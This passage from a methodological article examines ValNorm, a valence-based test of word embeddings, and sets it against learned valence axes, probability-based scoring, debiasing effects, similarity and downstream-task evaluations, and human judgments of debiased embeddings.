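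Whitening can also hide the effects of debiasing, including any damage. Some debiasing methods apply one linear transformation *A* to the whole vocabulary, for instance to shrink a gender direction without deleting it. This changes the covariance matrix from Σ to *A*Σ*A*ᵀ. If *A* is invertible, whitening the altered vectors with the new matrix gives the original whitened vectors again, apart from a rotation, which doesn't change any cosines. A tester can keep the effects measurable by whitening both versions with the original model's *μ* and Σ.

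### Learning a valence axis

Another way to deal with anisotropy is to stop using cosines. In *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) learned a valence axis by training a linear classifier on pleasant and unpleasant words, as Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan had done earlier for grammatical gender. A word's score is the dot product of its vector with that axis. In the top layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the ValNorm score was 0.56 with cosines and 0.81 with dot products. Dot products also did better in the upper layers of the four other models they tested.

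The small example shows why, since projecting the target onto the first coordinate gives 1 in all three rows, whatever the third coordinate is. A component that all words share adds the same number to every score, which doesn't change the correlation. The classifier can also give little weight to a large coordinate that doesn't separate the two groups.

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a flat boundary can separate practically any fifty words into any two groups, so a learned axis that separates the fifty anchor words correctly is no evidence that it captures valence. The axis has to be tested on other rated words. If the anchors remain on Bellezza's list, the test includes words whose correct side the classifier has already learned. By the same rough calculation as for ValNorm, including them could raise a correlation from 0.79 to 0.81.

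*Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to four newer models with seven or eight billion parameters, using ValNorm's fifty anchors for training. Projections of the last token of each word correlated with Bellezza's ratings at 0.75 in Qwen2.5, 0.84 in Mistral, 0.86 in Llama 3 and 0.87 in Llama 3.1. Using the first token instead lowered the correlation for Llama 3.1 to 0.37, a much larger difference than any between the four models.

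Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found a valence direction without using pleasant and unpleasant anchor words. They ran 211,225 short texts labelled with emotions through Llama 3.1 and, for each of 27 emotions, subtracted the average vector of neutral texts from the average vector of texts with that emotion. They then asked the model to rate the 27 emotion labels for valence and arousal, and used regression to find the directions that best reproduced its ratings. The valence direction was nearly the same when fitted to human ratings of the labels, with a cosine above 0.90 between the two in every layer.

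Sun and colleagues then projected 44,728 words from Mohammad's lexicon onto these axes. The correlation with human ratings reached 0.71 for valence, in layer 6, but only 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the difference to the lack of context, since it is hard to tell from a single word how excited a speaker is.

They also tested whether the valence axis affects what the model writes. Adding the axis to the model's vectors during text generation raised the valence of the text by 0.75 on a five-point scale, as judged by a separate program, and subtracting it lowered the valence by 0.73. ValNorm has no equivalent experiment. A high correlation shows that a researcher can read valence from the vectors, but not that changing them along this axis would change a model's output.

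How early valence appears probably depends on the model. In Google's Gemma, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* found that the correlation with human valence ratings of emotion words was 0.48 before the first layer and rose to 0.72 about two thirds of the way through the model.

### Reading valence from predictions

The Relative Probability Association Metric in *RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026) uses a language model's next-word predictions instead of its internal vectors. The prompt states that two words are associated, gives the target word as the first and stops before the second. RPAM converts the model's prediction scores for the fifty anchors into probabilities that add up to 1, then compares the probabilities of the pleasant anchors with those of the unpleasant ones.

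Converting to relative probabilities matters because some prompts make all the anchors more likely. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.0004 to a pleasant anchor and 0.0001 to an unpleasant one after one target word, and 0.04 and 0.03 after another. The plain differences are 0.0003 and 0.01, so the second target looks more pleasant. As shares of the two anchors' total, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20 for the first target and 0.57 and 0.43 for the second, which reverses the order. With GPT-2 and Bellezza's list, the relative probabilities gave correlations of 0.79 and 0.85 for two prompts, while the absolute probabilities gave −0.37 and 0.02.

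Hodel and colleagues report that RPAM outperforms the earlier record of 0.76 for GPT-2, but that figure is VAST's neutral score for the last layer. VAST reached 0.87 in layer 8, which RPAM has not beaten. Hodel and colleagues chose the prompt wording by trying variants on GPT-2 and comparing the results with human valence ratings, among other data, which favours RPAM on this model. RPAM's rank correlations with Bellezza's ratings were about 0.7 for two versions of the newer Mistral model.

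RPAM's advantage is that it is close to what a model writes. Hodel and colleagues asked the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions to rate Bellezza's words from 1 to 5, and RPAM's scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its answers. The answers correlated with the human ratings at 0.89, better than RPAM's scores did, so asking a model directly predicts human opinion better when the model can answer. RPAM also works with models that cannot follow such a request, but the tester needs access to the probabilities, which some companies withhold.

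### Why the correlations cannot be ranked

| | Model | Source of the word score | Rated words | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and Caliskan | GPT-2, layer 8 | Cosines with anchors, two directions removed | 399 | 0.87 (Pearson) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four models | Projection, axis learned from anchors | 399 | 0.75–0.87 (Pearson) |
| Hodel and colleagues | GPT-2 | Relative probabilities of anchors | 399 | 0.79–0.85 (Pearson), 0.67–0.72 (rank) |
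| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1, layer 6 | Projection, axis learned from emotions | 44,728 | 0.71 (Pearson) |

Zhang and colleagues got a correlation of 0.87 with human ratings from the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and Sun and colleagues got 0.71 from the same model. They used different axes, but also different word lists, which alone could explain the gap. By the formula for range restriction, they would do so if errors were the same size on both lists and the ratings on Sun and colleagues' longer list had about a third of the variance of those on Bellezza's. Sun and colleagues' axis may therefore be just as good.

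The kind of correlation also affects the comparison. For RPAM on GPT-2, the Pearson and rank correlations for the same scores and words differ by 0.12 or 0.13, which is more than most of the differences between methods in the table. A fair ranking would need to test every method with the same model, the same word list without the anchors, and the same kind of correlation, with the layer and prompt chosen on a separate set of words.

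### Debiased language models

None of these studies compared its valence scores with human ratings before and after debiasing a language model. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest using their method to check whether bias mitigation has reduced bias, not whether it has damaged the model. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) also uses valence as a baseline for measuring bias, but in models that connect images with text. It correlates the valence of an image with the average valence of the 500 sentences that a model retrieves for it.

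Xiao and Li altered contextual vectors, but they checked occupation words instead of valence. Their published formula is puzzling because it removes the gender direction from each occupation word's vector, then takes the cosine of the result with what appears to be the same direction. If so, the cosine is zero for every word, regardless of any change in its meaning. Measuring any remaining difference between "actor" and "actriz" would require other directions.

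The study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to a valence check. They gave each model descriptions of a person that combined twelve attributes, such as "white" or "black" and "tall" or "short", and measured how the valence of "person" varied across the combinations. They then told each model to review its answer for stereotypes and measured again. The variance fell by 73 to 88 per cent on average, depending on the model. But when they compared opposite groups and divided each gap by the spread of the scores, this scaled gap shrank in only 53 to 70 per cent of cases, and some biases grew.

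One possible explanation is that the longer conversation made all the "person" vectors more alike. Halving every valence score would cut the variance by 75 per cent without changing any standardised gap between groups. Zhang and colleagues cannot rule this out, because they tested their valence axis against Bellezza's ratings only before the review. Repeating the test afterwards would show whether the axis still ordered words correctly. But a correlation cannot detect uniform shrinkage, so they would also need to compare the spread of scores for ordinary words before and after the review.

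Such a test would have to include the instruction to review, because a prompt doesn't alter the model's weights. Without it, "This is" followed by a rated word would produce exactly the same vector as before. For debiasing that does alter the weights, VAST's neutral sentences would be enough, with the same layer, word piece and corrections in both runs. Even then, a higher score after debiasing would not necessarily mean better semantic quality. If the debiasing happened to remove one of the dominant directions, the score could rise, as it did in GPT-2's last layer, only because the cosines had become easier to interpret.

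## What the score leaves unmeasured

ValNorm's score concerns only pleasantness, though Toney and Caliskan describe it as a test of an embedding's "semantic quality". Most of what people know about a word has little to do with its pleasantness.

### A perfect score from almost no meaning

Vectors that contain nothing except pleasantness can get a perfect score. Take a small version of the test with two pleasant anchors, at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and two unpleasant ones, at (−0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71). Rescale the human ratings to run from −1 to 1, and give each word with rating *v* the vector $(v, \sqrt{1-v^2})$, which has length 1. Its average cosine is 0.71*v* with the pleasant anchors and −0.71*v* with the unpleasant ones, and the standard deviation of its four cosines is always 0.71. The word valence score is therefore exactly 2*v*:

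| | Human rating | Vector | Word valence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| banquet | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 |
| hat | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| cancer | −0.8 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 |
| prison | −0.8 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 |

This embedding's correlation with the ratings is 1, but it gives "cancer" and "prison" the same vector. It also doesn't connect cancer with hospitals or prisons with courts.

Real embeddings contain far more than this, but ValNorm would not detect the same confusion in them. "Cancer" and "prison" are both unpleasant anchors on the actual list, and SC-WEAT uses the unpleasant anchors only as a set, so swapping the two words' vectors in a good embedding would leave every other word's score unchanged. If both are also target words, their own scores would swap, but this hardly matters because both are very unpleasant. If "cancer" is 0.2 standard deviations below "prison" in both the ratings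 and the scores, the swap lowers a correlation over 399 words by 0.2 × 0.2/399, or about 0.0001. Yet the nearest neighbours of "cancer" would become words like "jail" and "inmate". A similarity test would detect this if its word pairs included either word.

### The case for valence, and for power and danger

Toney and Caliskan argue that valence is one of the principal dimensions of people's responses to words, though they don't claim it is the whole of meaning. They also argue that it shapes attitudes and that people agree on it widely enough for it to serve as a standard. They expect it to be useful in practice, since estimates of words' emotional ratings can improve systems that detect sentiment or emotion.

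Valence seems the right choice if a test is to use only one of the three dimensions of valence, arousal and dominance. Evaluation, which corresponds to valence, was the leading dimension in Osgood's studies. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* compared English, Polish and French embeddings and found that the differences between languages were weaker and harder to interpret for valence than for the other two dimensions. Between English and Polish, for instance, words about talent, esteem and education leaned towards the Polish end, and words about accusation and suspicion towards the English end, but the paper treats this contrast as exploratory.

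Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2026), in *Ousiometrics*, question whether valence, arousal and dominance are the right dimensions. They reanalysed the ratings that Mohammad published in 2018 for about 20,000 English words and found that the three dimensions were not independent. Valence and dominance correlated at 0.49, arousal and dominance at 0.30, and valence and arousal at −0.27. They therefore used singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the ratings vary most, and named the three directions goodness, aggression and structure. The first two account for 91 per cent of the variation, compared with 72 per cent for valence and arousal.

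They then rotated the goodness and aggression axes by 45 degrees, which gives one axis from weak to powerful and another from safe to dangerous. The new axes together explain as much as the old ones, but the rotation introduces a correlation of −0.22 between them. They prefer the new axes because these better match how people use words. The most used words in English fiction, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, talk radio and Twitter lean clearly towards safety, and the danger axis captures this pattern better than goodness or aggression does. Dodds and colleagues conclude that the well-known preference for positive words is a side effect of a preference for safe ones.

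This is less of a threat to ValNorm than the paper's subtitle suggests, which puts the new framework in place of valence, arousal and dominance. Valence remains the rated quality with the largest share of the variation, at 44 per cent, and it contributes more than dominance or arousal to goodness. But the result does show what a valence score mixes together. Their equations for the new axes can be inverted to give

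$$\text{valence} \approx 0.50 \times \text{power} - 0.72 \times \text{danger} + 0.48 \times \text{lack of structure}$$

"Success" is pleasant mainly because it is powerful, and "serenity" mainly because it is safe. A change that made a word more powerful by 0.20 and more dangerous by 0.14 would leave its valence almost the same, because the two effects nearly cancel. Debiasing might well cause such changes. "Strong" and "powerful" lean towards the male end of Dev and Phillips's gender direction, so removing that direction could reduce the difference between powerful and weak words. The ValNorm score would reflect only about half of that loss.

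A version of ValNorm for power or dominance would be easy to make, with 25 strong and 25 weak words as anchors, but the human ratings used to test it would be less reliable than those for pleasantness. Dodds and colleagues cite a split-half reliability of 0.77 for the dominance ratings collected by Warriner and colleagues, which would limit even a perfect embedding to a correlation of about 0.88.

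Outside reactions to the study have been mixed. Marc Brysbaert, who helped compile Warriner's norms, told the magazine Discover that the new structure could well be better, partly because people find its contrasts easier to understand. In *Essence of meaning*, a June 2026 guest post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Shackleton suggests that the third axis may actually separate animate from inanimate things. One reader replied that no small set of dimensions can distinguish the meanings of most words, and that language models need hundreds. Another objected to drawing conclusions about human language from English alone.

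The reader's point about dimensions also applies to ValNorm. Dodds and colleagues started from three ratings per word, so they could only rearrange those three. Ratings of valence, power and danger don't show that cancer is a disease and a prison is a building.

### Do such tests predict practical performance?

A narrow test may still predict how useful an embedding will be. The best-known studies of this question date from 2016 to 2019, when developers commonly fed static vectors into small systems, each built for a single task.

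Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer (2016), in *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations*, trained 21 embeddings and used each of them in several such systems. They then computed how closely the scores on intrinsic tests followed the systems' performance:

| | Sorting posts by topic | Detecting metaphors | Judging sentiment | Tagging parts of speech | Parsing sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
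| WordSim | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.46 | −0.38 | 0.68 |
| MEN | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.55 | −0.32 | 0.51 |
| SimLex | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.20 | −0.21 |
| QVEC-CCA | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

QVEC-CCA is their own test. It describes 4,199 nouns and verbs by how often each belongs to 41 categories of meaning. "Fish", for example, is an animal in 68 per cent of its uses and food in 16 per cent. The test computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vectors and a weighted sum of the categories, with the weights chosen to make the two sums correlate as highly as possible. This correlation is the score. For tagging and parsing, the test uses grammatical categories instead.

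The correlations are imprecise because they come from only 21 embeddings. Fisher's method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.79 for the correlation between MEN and sentiment, and the negative correlations with tagging could be due to chance. But the interval for QVEC-CCA and sentiment is 0.83 to 0.97, so QVEC-CCA's advantage over the similarity tests on that task is probably real. Similarity scores moderately predicted performance on tasks that depend on meaning, but were unreliable for tasks that depend on grammar.

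Hollenstein, de la Torre and colleagues (2019), in *CogniVal*, are more negative, citing 2016 work by Chiu and colleagues as showing that intrinsic results fail to predict performance on tasks. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, draw on Faruqui and colleagues' criticism of similarity tests. They accept that a similarity score cannot predict performance on tasks, but consider it informative about semantic quality.

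Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2019 with 16 embeddings. They objected that an earlier study had varied only how many neighbouring words the training considered, which developers rarely do. Analogy tests correlated most reliably with performance on the tasks, especially sentiment analysis, and larger similarity tests were more consistent than small ones.

Their results also show why prediction is difficult. They used each embedding in two kinds of neural network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Vectors from Dict2vec, which learns partly from dictionary definitions, came last of six in one kind of network, with 63 per cent of reviews correct, and second in the other, with 89 per cent. The vectors and the reviews were the same both times, so no single score for the embedding could have predicted both results.

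Hollenstein and colleagues instead tested how well word vectors predict people's eye movements and brain activity. The results correlated with performance on practical tasks, a finding they describe as exploratory but promising.

Toney and Caliskan did not compare ValNorm scores with performance on any practical task, and the 2022 study of gendered languages also used only intrinsic checks. Sentiment analysis is the obvious place to look for a link, because it depends on recognising pleasant and unpleasant words. A study like that of Tsvetkov and colleagues could measure the link, but it would need embeddings whose ValNorm scores differ more than those of the seven English ones did. Embeddings trained on text samples of very different sizes would provide a wider range.

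Performance on film reviews is irrelevant to researchers who use static vectors to measure attitudes, because measurement is their practical task. If they are measuring pleasantness, ValNorm tests something very close to that task.

### When people judged debiased embeddings

Human judges can notice damage that no automatic test was designed to find. Shin, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*, asked 18 people to judge analogies from seven embeddings. One was a 300-dimensional GloVe embedding trained on English Wikipedia, and the other six were debiased embeddings based on GloVe. Each embedding completed analogies that combined a pair of gendered words with a stereotyped word, such as "man is to woman as boss is to what?" The judges then decided whether each completed analogy was biased and whether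 they could infer a meaningful relationship from it.

| | Free of gender bias | Meaningful | Change in part-of-speech tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.447 | 0.875 | |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | 0.491 | 0.652 | −0.66% |
| Dev and Phillips's subtraction | 0.610 | 0.761 | −0.69% |
| Conceptor debiasing | 0.552 | 0.827 | −0.50% |
| Gender-preserving network on GN-GloVe | 0.328 | 0.421 | −3.56% |
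| Shin and colleagues, linear version | 0.644 | 0.683 | −0.29% |
| Shin and colleagues, kernel version | 0.615 | 0.744 | −0.12% |

The debiasing method of Bolukbasi and colleagues lowered the rating for meaning from 0.875 to 0.652 but hardly changed tagging performance. In two other tasks, dividing sentences into phrases and recognising names, the loss was below 0.01 per cent. If the published standard deviations describe the spread among the 18 judges, the rating for meaning fell by about five standard errors, while freedom from bias rose from 0.447 to 0.491, a gain of less than one standard error.

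This comparison is limited partly because the three benchmarks mostly test grammar and the recognition of names. Shin and colleagues report no similarity test or standard analogy test for these vectors, and the effect of Bolukbasi and colleagues' method on such tests has varied from one embedding to another. The judges also saw only 84 analogies, which would be twelve per embedding if the seven had equal shares.

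The questions also concern the very relationship that debiasing changes. To complete "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?", the embedding supplies the word *d* for which this dot product is largest:

$$d\cdot(c - a + b) = d\cdot c + d\cdot(b - a)$$

With "man" as *a* and "woman" as *b*, the difference *b* − *a* lies mostly along the gender direction. Debiasing makes neutral words perpendicular to that direction, so for them the last term is close to zero, and the best neutral answer is the word closest to *c*. "Man is to woman as boss is to supervisor" contains no stereotype, but it makes little sense as an analogy. Part of the fall to 0.652 may therefore result from successful debiasing, and the fall does not estimate how much meaning the whole vocabulary lost.

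The experiment is still a good reason not to rely on a single automatic check. Someone choosing among the six debiased embeddings by tagging alone would pick the kernel version of Shin and colleagues' method, which lost only 0.12 per cent, but the judges rated conceptor debiasing higher for meaning. Tagging did identify the worst embedding, rated 0.421, but it didn't separate the others as the judges' ratings did. ValNorm could fail in the same way, because words like "boss" and "homemaker" can keep their pleasantness while the analogies they form stop making sense.

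### Bias that survives

A steady ValNorm score is also no evidence that debiasing has worked. A method that did nothing would leave the score and every stereotype in the embedding unchanged. A method can also remove a gender direction completely and keep the score steady, but still leave words grouped by stereotype.

Gonen and Goldberg found such groups with a clustering test, which Shin and colleagues repeated on their own vectors. The test takes the 500 words that lean most towards "he" in the original embedding and the 500 that lean most towards "she". A program then divides their debiased vectors into two clusters by position alone. If debiasing had removed the stereotype, the clusters would be unrelated to the words' original lean. Gonen and Goldberg also showed that one can recover a profession's original bias from the share of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours.

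The formula for a cosine after removal explains how the groups survive. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.60, and each has a component of 0.3 along the gender direction. Afterwards their cosine is

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.3 \times 0.3}{1 - 0.3^2} = \frac{0.51}{0.91} = 0.56$$

When debiasing removes one direction from the embeddings, "nurse" stays almost as close to its neighboring words as before, because most of their similarity lies in other directions. ValNorm scores tend to change little for the same reason, since the pleasantness of a word such as "sunrise" also lies mostly in other directions.

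Even tests of bias can give conflicting results for the same vectors. In Shin and colleagues' experiment, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues roughly halved the WEAT effect that links men with careers and women with family, from 1.61 to 0.84. The effect for science and art went from 1.26 to −0.75, a sizeable stereotype in the opposite direction. Anyone who reports a ValNorm score for a debiased embedding therefore also needs to report several measures of bias.

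### Social words in the rating list

Toney and Caliskan distinguish valence from prejudice by the kind of word involved. They write that dislike of cancer may be acceptable in a text, but that dislike of a race is harmful. They describe the words on Bellezza's list as "non-discriminatory" and say that they don't refer to social groups. The list doesn't quite fit this description, since it includes "woman", "nazi" and "hitler".

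Nearly everyone finds "nazi" unpleasant, so an embedding that lost this association would have lost something people know about the word. But people find the word unpleasant because they morally judge a political movement, so a widely shared rating can also be a social attitude. The rating for "woman" is an attitude towards half of humanity, held by American college students in the 1980s. If gender debiasing moves "woman" away from that rating, the change counts as an error under ValNorm, even if the debiasing was meant to reduce such attitudes.

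If debiasing moved the score of one fairly pleasant word by a full standard deviation, a ValNorm score based on 399 words would change by only about 0.001. Researchers can also avoid words such as "woman", "nazi", "hitler" and "easter" by using the existing 381-word version, which leaves out the 18 words missing from ANEW or Warriner's norms.

Social judgments among the anchors are harder to avoid, and they matter more because each anchor affects the score of every target word. The pleasant anchors include "family" and "diploma", and the unpleasant ones include "divorce", "poverty" and "jail". If newspapers often mention a group in reports on poverty, its name will move towards the unpleasant anchors, whether or not the writers dislike the group. This matters because Toney and Caliskan suggest using the measurement to detect derogatory attitudes towards social groups.

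### ValNorm beside other tests

The best reply to these criticisms is that ValNorm can be used alongside other tests. Tsvetkov and colleagues write that an intrinsic test based on general properties of words checks for knowledge that is necessary but may not be sufficient, and pleasantness can fairly be regarded this way. Vectors that carried only valence would pass ValNorm but fail a similarity test. Similarity tests, however, can miss a large loss of information about pleasantness.

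Spliethöver and colleagues trained embeddings on more than 500,000 articles from 47 American news outlets to see whether liberal and conservative outlets differ in their social biases. Because small bodies of text give poor vectors, they tested each embedding on WordSim and MEN before interpreting its WEAT results. But their tests of ethnic and religious bias used pleasant and unpleasant words as anchors, and a good score on these similarity tests doesn't show that an embedding separates pleasant words from unpleasant ones. A WEAT effect near zero could therefore mean either an unprejudiced outlet or a poor embedding. ValNorm would have helped distinguish the two, because it checks for that separation using ratings of ordinary words unrelated to the groups under study.
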